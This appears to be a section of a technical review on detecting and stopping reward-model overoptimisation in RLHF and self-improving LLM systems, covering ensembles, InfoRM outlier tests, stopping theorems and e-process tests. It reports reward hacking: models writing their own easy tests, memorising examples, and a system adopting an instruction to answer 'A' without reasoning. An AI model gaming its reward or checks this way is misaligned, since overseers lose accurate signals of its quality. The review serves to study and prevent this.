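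In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) reported that in their runs at Anthropic, the judge's score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence for much of training. Small changes should produce this pattern, because when the model moves by a small amount $\delta$, the score changes in proportion to $\delta$ and the KL divergence in proportion to $\delta^2$. They hoped that such regularities might help to detect unexpected behaviour. The natural alarm would be a departure from the straight line that relates the score to the square root of the KL divergence. But the line describes the judge's score, not quality, and in the idealised rounds that score stays exactly on the line while the gold score is already falling.

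### Two judges from two halves of the data

Bai and colleagues also tested directly whether the language model was exploiting its reward model. They split their preference comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained language models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, against the first reward model and scored the answers with both. At every size, the two reward models' scores were close at first and later diverged, with the first model's scores higher. In their main example, the gap opened after about 150,000 training samples.

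To see what the gap measures, split each judge's average score on the current answers into quality $\bar q$, an error $\bar b$ that both judges share, and an error of its own:

$$\bar r_1 = \bar q + \bar b + \bar e_1, \qquad \bar r_2 = \bar q + \bar b + \bar e_2, \qquad \bar r_1 - \bar r_2 = \bar e_1 - \bar e_2$$

Training against the first judge favours answers with a high $e_1$ but does not select for a high $e_2$. The gap therefore widens as the model exploits mistakes that only the first judge makes. Bai and colleagues call this overfitting, but by the definitions used here it is overoptimisation, because both judges score the same answers, so the difference comes from the judges, not the prompts.

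Quality cancels out of the gap, so a widening gap doesn't prove quality is falling. If quality rises by 1 point and $e_1$ by 0.5, the gap grows by 0.5 while the model is still improving. In Bai and colleagues' runs, training also raised the second judge's scores, so stopping as soon as a gap appeared might have lost real gains. It is probably better to end training when the second judge's score peaks and to treat the gap as a reason to check more often.

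The shared error also cancels out, which is more dangerous. Suppose both judges overrate long answers, and training raises the shared error $\bar b$ by 2 points while quality falls by 1. Both scores then rise by 1 point, and no gap appears between them. Bai and colleagues say their experiments are not conclusive for this reason.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models share errors through their pretraining as well as their preference data. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times for each task. This gave them 25 reward models per task and size, all about equally accurate on held-out data. They then used one reward model to pick the best of several answers and scored that answer with the others. Reward models that shared a pretrained model with the one that picked the answer scored it much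 more favourably than the rest did.

Bai and colleagues built both judges from base models with the same pretraining data, so Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that the gap understated the problem. A second judge built on a different base model should give a clearer warning. Splitting the comparisons also leaves each judge with only half of them to learn from.

A cruder check needs only one reward model. It compares the scores of the model's current answers with the scores in the reward model's own training data. Early in their project, Bai and colleagues had many models that recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Scores on harmlessness prompts had reached the upper tail of the comparison data, where the reward model had seen few examples, while scores on helpfulness prompts were still well within the usual range.

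They concluded that the model was overoptimised for harmlessness and probably undertrained for helpfulness. An average over all prompts could have hidden this, and ending the run would have left the model unhelpful. They trained on a larger share of helpfulness prompts instead, which partly solved the problem.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble extends the comparison to several reward models. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores $R_1, \ldots, R_k$ for an answer in three ways:

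$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \big(R_i - R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2$$

In the bread example, suppose the five models score the concise answer A at 1.1, 0.9, 1, 1 and 1, and the padded answer C at 3, 1, 0, 1 and 0. Both have a mean of 1. The worst-case score is 0.9 for A and 0 for C. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the variance penalty leaves A at 0.998 and cuts C to 0.4. Training on the mean rewards C as much as A, even though C's mean depends on a single score of 3.

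Coste and colleagues tested these rewards against a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters. The language model had 1.4 billion parameters, and most of the judges had 44 million. In some experiments they flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among people. With best-of-n sampling on the noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell when they used the mean reward, but not when they used the worst-case or variance-penalized reward. The ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 75% higher than the average for a single judge. With PPO, the worst-case and variance-penalized rewards reduced the decline, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty.

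These results show that disagreement between reward models contains information about overoptimisation. Coste and colleagues used it to change the reward rather than to decide when to stop, so their method has no stopping threshold. A team could track the average variance of the reward models' scores on current answers and end training when it has grown by a set factor. If the reward already includes a variance penalty, the model learns to avoid answers that raise the variance, so this check should probably use reward models that play no part in training.

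Every 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning on a summarisation task, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty, and it was lower between reward models with different pretraining. A stopping rule based on agreement would need a level that coincides with peak quality, and they did not test whether there is one.

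Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs also produced better models. On the summarisation task, best-of-n sampling with the largest such ensemble beat the starting model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% when the members shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model.

Still, Eisenstein and colleagues identified five faults that the ensembles did not prevent. After training for helpfulness, about half of the answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. Training for factual accuracy instead made summaries shorter and less likely to include numbers. The reward models all scored each change as an improvement.

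Their explanation is that ensembles measure uncertainty well for borderline cases like those in their training data, where members tend to disagree, but far from that data the members may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble with a shared bias converges to the model that is best by the biased average reward, so adding members removes their independent errors but not the shared one.

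A simple count can catch some faults that an ensemble misses. For example, one line of code can compute the share of answers containing lists, and a rise from 8% to 50% is hard to overlook. However, counts only catch faults that someone has thought to count.

### Outliers in a reward model's representation

InfoRM is a reward model whose design makes unfamiliar answers easier to spot. A 2024 conference paper introduced it, and Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, added a statistical test for outliers. InfoRM compresses each prompt and answer into a vector $s$ of 128 or 256 numbers, with some random noise, and computes the reward from that vector alone. For a winning input $x_w$ and a losing input $x_l$, training maximises

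$$\log\sigma\big(r(x_w)-r(x_l)\big) \;-\; \eta \sum_{x \in \{x_w,\,x_l\}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(s \mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big]$$

The first term rewards correct rankings. The second, weighted by $\eta$, penalizes information in the vector by pulling it towards a standard normal distribution $\mathcal N(0,I)$ that is the same for every answer. The aim is to discard features that don't help predict preferences, such as length.

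For the outlier test, the team first has the model write answers before preference training. InfoRM turns these into vectors, from which the team computes the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the vectors vary in each direction. During training, it measures how far each new answer lies from this cluster with the squared Mahalanobis distance:

$$D^2(s) = (s-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(s-\mu)$$

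This distance treats a deviation as large if ordinary answers vary little in that direction. Suppose the vectors have two uncorrelated numbers, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An answer that is 1 unit from the mean on the first number has $D^2 = 1$, which is unremarkable. An answer that is 0.5 units from the mean on the second has $D^2 = 25$, even though it is closer to the mean in Euclidean distance.

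If the initial model's vectors follow a normal distribution, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per dimension of the vector. An answer's p-value is then the chance that an ordinary answer would lie at least as far out. In two dimensions, 1% of ordinary answers have a $D^2$ above 9.2, and in 128 dimensions the cut-off is about 168. Miao and colleagues call the share of answers with a p-value below 0.01 the Mahalanobis outlier probability, or MOP.

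The tests covered four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 15 data sets. GPT-4 labelled answers as reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward) if they were repetitive, needlessly cautious or off topic. These answers lay far from the initial cluster, while the trained model's other answers stayed close to it. In training with an ordinary reward model, MOP started low and then rose sharply. Win rates judged by GPT-4 fell in the later stages of the same kind of run.

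Miao and colleagues then used MOP to stop a run early. They trained Llama2-7B against an ordinary reward model, with InfoRM as a separate monitor. On two sets of prompts, the stopped model had a higher GPT-4 win rate than a model trained the same way without early stopping. It also beat a model trained with a KL penalty, whose weight they had chosen by hand from eight values.

This is the most direct evidence that an internal signal can improve the final model, but the paper shows the win rates only in a chart and gives no MOP threshold for ending the run. The baseline is also fairly easy to beat, because if quality falls in the later stages, stopping at almost any earlier point would be better than running to the end. A better test would compare stopping on MOP with stopping at a fixed earlier point, at a KL limit, and at the best checkpoint by an outside measure.

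The method needs InfoRM's representation. Miao and colleagues found that outliers in an ordinary reward model were more scattered and did not reliably indicate reward hacking. Distances in InfoRM may also miss some kinds of fault, such as a wrong fact in a fluent answer, since GPT-4 looked for only three conspicuous kinds.

Miao and colleagues filtered out the most extreme answers to make the normal distribution fit better. This narrows the cluster, so more than 1% of ordinary answers may count as outliers. MOP's value on fresh answers from the initial model is therefore a better baseline than 1%.

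InfoRM is useful as a monitor, but models can still exploit it when they are trained against it. On harmlessness prompts with Qwen2.5-7B, models trained against InfoRM won 29.7% of comparisons and lost 37.8% against models trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty. Miao and colleagues reduced the remaining exploitation by subtracting the Mahalanobis distance from the reward. As with ensemble variance, training on the distance probably makes it less useful as a warning sign.

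The language model's hidden states, the numbers it passes between its layers, are another possible signal. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) compared them for eight overoptimised answers and eight normal ones. The two groups differed clearly, but 16 answers are too few to support a stopping rule. Hidden states for the same answer also changed a lot between training steps, so a detector set up early in the run might become unreliable later. InfoRM avoids this problem because it stays fixed while the language model trains.

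### Predicting the onset before training

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict, before a run begins, when reward hacking will take over. Their data covers 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In each run, they deliberately left one of two loopholes open. In most runs, the model could write its own test function and pass by making the tests too easy. In the others, it could memorise the examples in the problem statement. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploit the loophole.

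The starting rate of hacking did not reliably predict when onset would come. A model that exploited the loophole more often before training could still reach onset later. Sampling more answers per problem tended to bring onset forward, probably because the model was more likely to discover the loophole. In the tests, ordering the problems from easy to hard also led to earlier onset than many other orders.

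For each problem, their simulator stores the probabilities that the model's answer is correct, a hack, or neither. At each simulated step, it draws answers from these probabilities and then updates the probabilities. The size of each update comes from real reference runs and accounts for how a rewarded hack on one problem affects other problems. Repeating the simulation gives a range of onset times.

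Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the median onset for eight new training recipes on the larger one. The predictions were off by 11.3% on average. Using five real runs of each recipe to predict five others gave an error of 23.5%. The rank correlation between the simulator's predictions and actual onset across recipes was 0.85. One recipe had zero error under both methods, probably because its runs typically never reached onset, in which case the paper records the final step. Without that recipe, the errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

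The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours and a single run of the larger model about 49, so the simulator saves GPU time after roughly three candidate recipes. Deng and colleagues used it to choose four orders for the training problems. In real runs, onset came 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones.

Preference judging lacks the labels that made this possible. Deng and colleagues knew the loophole in advance and had a full set of tests for each problem, so software could sort every answer into one of the three groups. In chat, answers are padded or flattering to varying degrees, and nobody has a complete list of the judge's errors. A team could have people or a trusted judge label answers from small reference runs, but it would still need an outside measure for those runs. Retraining the judge between rounds would also change which answers earn a reward,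 which the simulator cannot represent.

Onset as the paper defines it also comes too late for a stopping rule, because half of the answers are already hacks by then. The simulated curves could give an earlier warning, such as the step at which 5% of answers are hacks, but the paper tested only the 50% threshold.

### What each signal can detect

| Signal | What it needs | What it can detect | What it can miss |
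|---|---|---|---|
| KL limit | The initial model, and a limit set for the same judge and training method | Large changes that often accompany overoptimisation or forgetting | Whether the changes are good or bad |
| Gap between two judges | A second reward model, ideally with different data and a different base model | Overoptimisation of errors that only the first judge makes | Errors that both judges share |
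| Ensemble disagreement | Several reward models, ideally with different pretraining | Overoptimisation of errors that vary between members | Errors that all members share |
| Representation outliers | InfoRM, and answers from the initial model | Overoptimisation that makes answers unusual in InfoRM's representation | Faults in answers that otherwise look normal |
| Simulation before training | Small reference runs with every answer labelled | When a known form of reward hacking will become common | Faults that nobody has labelled |

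Most of these five signals concern overoptimisation. KL divergence can also be a weak sign of forgetting, but none of the five is designed to detect overfitting or saturation. A team therefore still needs the separate checks described earlier for forgetting, overfitting and saturation.

The signals also differ in how much compute they add to a run. KL divergence takes little enough to check at every step of reinforcement learning, and a second reward model only has to score answers that the model has already written. A practical rule is to run a full set of outside tests when either signal gives a warning, and to end training only if those tests confirm a decline. A false alarm then adds one round of testing instead of ending the run early.

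## Stopping rules that come with a proof

A team using the warning signs in the last section still has to decide how much KL divergence, or how many outliers, should end a run. Two papers derive the threshold from a proof instead. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the judge's error is limited and its scores have no random noise. Yin, Liu and Qi (2026), in *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?*, allow noisy scores but assume that they measure the right thing.

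### A model as a point in space

Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. To study it, Karwowski and colleagues describe a policy, the rule by which a system chooses its actions, by how often it takes each action in each situation. This is the policy's occupancy measure:

$$\eta^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s,\ a_t = a \mid \pi)$$

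Here $s$ is a situation, $a$ is an action, and the discount factor $\gamma$ gives later steps less weight. The policy's expected reward is the weighted sum $J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \eta^{\pi}(s,a)\,R(s,a)$.

Suppose a language model answers only the bread question and can write only the concise answer A, the wrong answer B or the padded answer C. If each answer counts as one action, the occupancy measure is the three answer probabilities. They add up to one, so every possible model is a point in a triangle whose corners are the models that always write the same answer.

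Let the judge's scores be 0.9 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C, while the true qualities are 1, 0 and 0.6. Training starts with equal probabilities and moves in whichever direction raises the judge's average score fastest:

| Point on the path | A | B | C | Judge's average score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| B reaches zero | 47% | 0% | 53% | 0.95 | 0.79 |
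| End | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.60 |

At first, A and C both gain probability from B, which is a real improvement. When B's probability reaches zero, the path has to turn along that edge of the triangle, because the only way left to raise the judge's score is to replace A with C.

Karwowski and colleagues explain Goodhart's law in reinforcement learning this way. The possible occupancy measures always form a shape with flat sides, and the path turns further away from the judge's preferred direction each time it meets a new side. The KL-penalised optimum from the first section follows a smoother path, but in this example its true quality also rises to about 0.75 near $\beta = 0.26$, then falls towards 0.60 as the penalty weakens.

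### The stopping theorem

Adding the same amount to every answer's score does not change which model is best. Karwowski and colleagues therefore remove any part of a reward that no policy can affect, which in the bread example means subtracting the average score. The angle between the resulting vectors for the judge's reward and the true reward measures how much the two rewards disagree. At zero degrees, they rank all policies identically. In the bread example, the angle is 29 degrees.

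Let $R_1$ be the judge's reward (the proxy), $\tilde R_1$ its vector after this adjustment, and $\theta$ an upper bound, of at most 90 degrees, on the angle to the true reward. For any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$, the theorem says that some reward within that angle ranks $\pi$ above $\pi'$ if and only if

$$\frac{J_{R_1}(\pi') - J_{R_1}(\pi)}{\|\eta^{\pi'} - \eta^{\pi}\|} < \sin(\theta)\,\|\tilde R_1\|$$

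The left side is the judge's gain per unit of distance moved. The stopping rule applies the test to each step of training, ends the run the first time the inequality holds, and returns the policy from before that step. If the judge's gain per unit of distance keeps shrinking, as it does when training always takes the steepest direction, that policy has the best worst-case true reward of any in the run. (The paper's pseudocode prints the inequality the wrong way round.)

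Dividing both sides by $\|\tilde R_1\|$ turns the left side into the cosine of the angle between the step and the judge's vector. A step is therefore safe only if that angle is at most $90° - \theta$.

In a two-dimensional example, suppose the true reward lies within 30 degrees of the proxy and both vectors have length one. A step at 50 degrees to the proxy is at most 80 degrees from the true reward, so it raises the true reward by at least $\cos 80° = 0.17$ per unit of distance. A step at 65 degrees could be 95 degrees from the true reward and lower it by 0.09 per unit, or 35 degrees away and raise it by 0.82. The rule ends training in this second case, even though the step would lower the true reward only one time in 12 if every direction within 30 degrees of the proxy were equally likely.

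In the bread example, the step along the edge is at 85 degrees to the judge's vector. With a bound of 30 degrees, the rule stops at the corner of the path, where true quality is highest. If the team had wrongly assumed a bound of 5 degrees, the step would have barely passed the test, and training would have continued to the end.

### What the guarantee costs

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small artificial tasks, such as crossing a grid or avoiding a cliff, with up to 512 situations. For each task they drew a true reward at random, along with ten proxies at increasing distances from it. They then computed policies optimized more and more strongly for each proxy, which gave 30,400 data points. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, and the falls tended to be larger when the proxy was further from the true reward.

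The stopping rule prevented all of these falls, but it also gave up a lot of true reward compared with optimising fully. The average loss ranged from about 10% on randomly generated tasks to 44% on the cliff tasks. The median loss on the random tasks was close to zero, so a minority of runs lost a great deal.

True reward did not decline in about four fifths of the experiments, and stopping early didn't always help in the rest. The paper's fitted line shows the rule gaining more than it lost only when the decline would have exceeded about a fifth of the full range of true reward. The results vary widely around that line, but they suggest that the rule is worth using only where a decline would be very harmful.

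Karwowski and colleagues also describe a procedure that obtains a better proxy when a step is unsafe and then continues instead of stopping. They prove that it ends at the best policy if the bound on the angle shrinks to zero as the proxy improves.

### The angle for a language model

Both quantities in the theorem are hard to obtain for a language model. Distances between occupancy measures can be estimated from sampled behaviour, but Karwowski and colleagues warn that this may be resource-intensive and noisy. Long answers make the estimation even harder, because if each whole answer counts as one action, the distance depends on how often two sampled answers match word for word, which almost never happens.

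The angle is a bigger problem. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the amount of training data or from expert judgements, but it gives equal weight to every possible answer, including the vast majority that the model would never write and nobody will ever judge. In a space with so many dimensions, two unrelated vectors are almost at right angles. If the judge's scores on unfamiliar answers are close to random, a valid bound could therefore be near 90 degrees, and the rule would stop training almost at once. If the bound is too small, the guarantee no longer holds.

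Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a quantity that is easier to measure. This is the correlation $r$ between the judge's score and true quality on the starting model's own answers, which a team could estimate by having people rate a sample. They prove a lower bound on the change in true reward. Let $g$ be the rise in the judge's average score, in standard deviations of its scores for the starting model's answers. The new model is certain to be better than the starting model as long as

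$$g > \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

where $\chi^2$ is the average, over the starting model's answers, of the squared proportional change in an answer's probability. The correlation plays the role of $\cos\theta$, so $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ corresponds to $\sin\theta$. Answers that the starting model never writes no longer affect the measure of disagreement.

However, $\chi^2$ grows very fast. In the idealised rounds described earlier, with normally distributed scores, the guarantee holds only up to 0.6 nats of KL divergence at $r = 0.7$ and 1.4 nats at $r = 0.9$. A single round at $\beta = 0.1$ covered 4 nats, so a team that relied on this bound would stop partway through the first round, probably long before quality peaked. Laidlaw and colleagues use the result to design a training penalty rather than a stopping rule, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*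 (2026) builds a training objective on the same assumption.

If true quality has only one peak, a team could stop at the first real decline without using these bounds, though it would still have to tell that decline from chance variation. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which true quality has at most one peak when a single setting controls how strongly a method optimises the proxy.

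### Betting against further improvement

An ordinary significance test assumes that the team decides in advance when to look at the results, so it isn't suitable for deciding after each round whether to stop. If ten independent rounds each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 40%.

Yin and colleagues use a test that stays valid however often the team checks it. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets, prompt by prompt, that the latest round's gain is below the minimum worth having. If the expected gain is at or above that minimum, the bets are at best fair, so the gambler's expected wealth never exceeds one unit and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. Reaching 20 units is therefore evidence that the latest round's gain was too small to be worthwhile.

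Statisticians call such a record of wealth an e-process. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) defines it as a sequence of non-negative numbers whose expected value, if the hypothesis under test is true, is at most one at any stopping time. The stopping time may depend on everything observed so far.

Yin and colleagues designed their test for systems that improve by rewriting their own prompts or instructions. To adapt it to preference training, a validation judge could compare the new model's answers with the previous model's on $n$ prompts. Let $X_i$ be 1 if the new answer to prompt $i$ wins, −1 if it loses and 0 for a tie. Let $\varepsilon$ be the minimum worthwhile gain, measured as the share of wins minus the share of losses, and let $\lambda$ be the size of the bet. The round then multiplies the gambler's wealth by

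$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} \big[1 + \lambda(\varepsilon - X_i)\big]$$

Suppose a round has 5 wins, 10 losses and 85 ties, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.2$. Each win multiplies the wealth by 0.802, each loss by 1.202 and each tie by 1.002:

$$0.802^{5} \times 1.202^{10} \times 1.002^{85} \approx 2.5$$

The wealth is about 15 after three such rounds and about 38 after four. This exceeds the threshold of 20, so training stops after the fourth round.

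Good early rounds would delay this alarm. If the run had begun with a round of 20 wins, 5 losses and 75 ties, a gambler betting from the start would have had 0.035 units left after that round and only 1.3 after the four bad rounds. Yin and colleagues therefore add a new gambler with one unit at the start of every round, and stop when any gambler reaches the threshold.

The richest gambler's starting round also determines which version to return. A gambler who began betting too early would have lost money while the model was still improving, and one who began too late would have missed some of the winnings. In this example, the richest gambler began in round two, so the team would return the model from round one. Yin and colleagues prove that the error in locating the change shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ if the bet size is fixed and gains shift clearly from worthwhile to negligible.

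### What the threshold guarantees

When a new gambler starts in every round, the guarantee becomes that the average time until a false alarm is at least 20 rounds, if every round still brings an expected gain of at least $\varepsilon$. Each new gambler adds at most one unit to the expected total wealth, so the total takes at least 20 rounds on average to reach 20. The proof uses a method from *E-detectors* by Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), who tried it on a basketball team's results to find when the team had improved.

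This guarantee is much weaker than a 5% chance of wrongly stopping a run. A rule with a 5% chance of a false alarm in every round also averages 20 rounds before a false alarm, and it would wrongly stop 87% of improving runs within 40 rounds. The actual rate may be far lower, but the guarantee doesn't rule out one this high.

In a short run of three rounds, the chance of a false alarm is at most 15%, because each gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching the threshold by luck. Raising the threshold to 60 would lower that limit to 5%.

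### Results on prompts and skill documents

Yin and colleagues ran their main tests on SkillOpt, a system that repeatedly rewrites a skill document, a set of instructions that a language model reads before each task. SkillOpt keeps a new version only if it scores higher on the validation tasks. They set the minimum gain at 0.01 and the threshold at 20, and let the bet size adapt to earlier results. These are the results with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash:

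| Benchmark | Validation tasks | Stopped at round | Returned version | Tokens saved | Test accuracy at start | Full run | Returned version's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | 200 | 4 of 40 | Round 1 | 91.6% | 77.2% | 82.0% | 82.4% |
| GSM8K | 200 | 4 of 40 | Round 1 | 89.8% | 84.0% | 98.2% | 97.4% |
| OfficeQA | 24 | 8 of 16 | Round 4 | 48.4% | 14.5% | 33.7% | 32.6% |

On SearchQA, the system reached its final accuracy after one round, and the other 39 brought no measurable benefit. But the rule does not always stop training early. With Qwen3-32B on the same benchmark, it stopped training at round 12 and returned the version from round 8. On SpreadsheetBench, where validation accuracy rose from 37.5% to 70% over 16 rounds, it never triggered.

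The table shows no statistically clear difference between the full run and the returned version. The OfficeQA comparison has only 172 test questions, so the true difference could be anything from a loss of 8.7 points to a gain of 6.4. On GSM8K, the returned version scored 0.8 to 1.6 points lower than the full run with all three models tested. A repeat with half as many validation tasks came out 0.4 points higher, so any real loss is probably small. Yin and colleagues do not compare their rule with a simple patience rule, which might have saved much of the same computation.

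In round 16 of the full run on LiveMath, SkillOpt accepted instructions to answer "A" without reasoning, because "A" was the correct option unusually often. The stopping rule avoided this exploit because it had stopped in round 8 and returned the version from round 1.

But it did so only because real progress had ended long before. The exploit produced a large gain in measured accuracy, so if it had appeared in round 2, the test would have counted it as an improvement and training would have continued, because the rule relies entirely on its validation measure. Its guarantee also applies to gains on one fixed set of validation tasks, so gains that don't carry over to new tasks count as progress too.

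The experiments changed only prompts and skill documents, not model weights. Rejecting a document leaves the system unchanged, but in most of the preference-training runs described earlier, each round started from the latest model whether or not it had improved. Most of those runs also ended after three rounds, sooner than the rule would have stopped any run in the table.

### Few ties in chat

Preference comparisons raise another difficulty because a judge may pick a winner nearly every time. Two chat answers usually differ, whereas most outcomes stay the same when a system solves the same tasks before and after a small edit. If the new model wins 50 comparisons and loses 50, it has not improved, yet a bet of 0.2 would leave the gambler with 16% of the earlier wealth.

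Smaller bets solve this, and the adaptive scheme of Yin and colleagues would find them, but the evidence then accumulates slowly. This table shows roughly how many rounds the test needs to detect a complete plateau with 805 prompts, the size of AlpacaEval 2.0, if there are no ties and the bet is close to the best size:

| Minimum gain $\varepsilon$ | Equivalent win rate over the previous model | Rounds needed |
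|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 75 |
| 0.02 | 51% | 19 |
| 0.05 | 52.5% | 3 |
| 0.10 | 55% | 1 |

A minimum gain of 0.01 is therefore useless in a short run of preference training. A value between 0.05 and 0.10 is more practical, if the team is willing to stop when a round gains less than that. Comparing successive checkpoints within each round doesn't help, because the gain over each interval is smaller. If the team checked four times per round, with a quarter of the minimum gain at each check, the test would need four times as many rounds.

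### Allowing for noise and a biased judge together

A rule that covers both kinds of error would need a test that allows for chance and a limit, $b$, on how far the validation judge's measured gain can be from the true gain. To conclude that the true gain is below $\varepsilon$, the team would then have to show that the measured gain is below $\varepsilon - b$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $b = 0.03$, the gambler has to bet against a gain of 0.02, and the table gives 19 rounds instead of 3. If $b$ is 0.05 or more, a plateau can never trigger the alarm. More prompts would speed up the test but would not reduce $b$.

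The rule would also have to account for repeated use of the same validation prompts and for many decisions in one run. Several papers from 2026 address these problems, again for systems that edit their own prompts or tools. Shawn's *PACE* (2026) applies a betting test to each proposed update and accepts the update only with enough evidence of a gain. This limits the chance of a false acceptance in each decision, but not over the whole run. At a 5% error rate, 40 useless proposals could lead to two false acceptances on average.

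*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) presents TRUST, a method that limits the expected share of accepted updates that cause an unacceptable loss. TRUST also requires more evidence when a validation task may have been used before. In tests over 30 rounds on three benchmarks with two models, 45.6% of the updates accepted by a system that kept any higher score brought no real improvement, compared with 2.8% for TRUST. The average final gains were much closer, at 23.6 points for that system and 24.8 for TRUST.

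Stricter control can prevent any improvement. In the same tests, two methods, designed to limit the chance of even one false acceptance in the whole run, accepted only three updates between them. TRUST's formal guarantee is looser and, with the settings used, allows up to 30% of accepted updates to lower the score by 10 points or more. The guarantee also depends on a correction for reused tasks, which the team has to choose because Gao, Qi and Cui have no way to determine the right value from the data.

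*Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents BranchCert, a method that comes closer to a stopping signal. BranchCert compares a batch of candidates with the current version and returns one of three verdicts: accept a named candidate, none is better, or undecided. It limits the chance of any wrong verdict across all rounds. In six recorded runs in which a model rewrote its own system prompt, BranchCert decided every round correctly after reading an average of 19.4% of the scores. A verdict that none is better applies only to that batch, so a later round could still produce a better candidate.

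None of these methods accounts for a biased score, but an idea in BranchCert might help. BranchCert predicts each score difference in advance and bets only on the prediction errors, so poor predictions increase the number of scores it needs but don't weaken the guarantee. A team could try using an automatic judge's verdicts as the predictions and human verdicts as the scores. The judge's errors would then increase the number of human labels needed without making the conclusion less reliable. The guarantee would still cover only what those people prefer, including any liking they have for long or flattering answers.

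## Changing the training loop instead of stopping it

When scores fall, a team can repair the training loop instead of ending it. A third round applies the same procedure as the first, so if it does harm, some part of the procedure has probably gone wrong, such as the labels, the judge, the reference model or the starting weights. Stopping at the peak avoids the harm but gives up any later gains from a repaired loop. Meta's long series of chat models suggests that training for many rounds isn't harmful in itself if each round has new data and a retrained judge. Possible repairs include new problems in each round, length penalties and the softer targets in S-SPPO, all described earlier.

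To test this argument, a team can change one part of the loop and keep the number of rounds the same. If the decline disappears, the number of rounds alone did not cause it. But a short run can't show whether the change removed the peak or only delayed it. In the invented overoptimisation curve used earlier, the gold score peaks after two rounds when $b = 0.4$. With a better judge that lowers $b$ to 0.35, the score rises over the first three rounds, from 1.51 to 2.06 to 2.24, then falls to 2.18 in the fourth. Other changes leave the peak where it was and only reduce the harm from training past it.

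### Retraining the judge

Wolf and Kirk tested several such changes in iterated RLHF, where the judge learns from new comparisons in every round. The latest language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters chose the better answer in each pair. A new judge with 70 million parameters learned from these choices, and a language model with 410 million parameters then trained against it for 6,000 steps of PPO. They ran four rounds, mostly with eight random seeds, and checked the results on 2,000 unseen instructions.

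In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that distance and beyond if the language model restarted from its initial version each round. The judge's scores had also moved much closer to the gold scores. Most of the improvement came within three rounds.

Retraining therefore delayed the peak and made the fall after it less severe, but some overoptimisation remained after four rounds in every variant. In every round, the distribution of the judge's scores also drifted away from the gold model's at high KL divergence, and the average scores did not fully show this drift. A team that retrains its judge still has to decide how far to train in each round.

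Wolf and Kirk trained the judge on all the comparisons so far, only the latest 1,000, or a sample of about 1,000 drawn from all rounds. Using all the comparisons worked best from the second round onwards, especially between 50 and 200 nats. By round four, that judge had four times as much data as the others, which probably explains part of its advantage. But judges trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons were also much better than the first round's judge, so it matters which answers the comparisons cover. The experiments did not include a single round with 4,000 comparisons of the initial model's answers, which would have shown how much of the gain required repeated rounds.

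Pooling needs no extra labels but adds computation. Over four rounds, the judges process a total of 10,000 comparisons per epoch instead of 4,000. Combining the old judges by averaging their scores or weights brought no clear gain over using only the latest one. With 160-million-parameter judges, by round four, averaging their scores or taking the lowest score came close to matching pooling.

As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold model both labelled the answers and defined quality, so retraining could not pass on biases that human labellers share. The models were also very small, and the KL penalty weight was only 0.0001, which let them move much further from their starting point than models do in many preference-training runs. The advantage of pooling may hold for larger models, but the 200-nat limit and the plateau after three rounds may not.

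### When retraining reinforces errors

Retraining a judge can also make it worse. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, showed that ordinary iterated RLHF ignores how each update changes the answers the language model writes, and therefore what the judge learns next. If the model mostly writes answers that the judge overrates, retraining the judge on them can reinforce the error.

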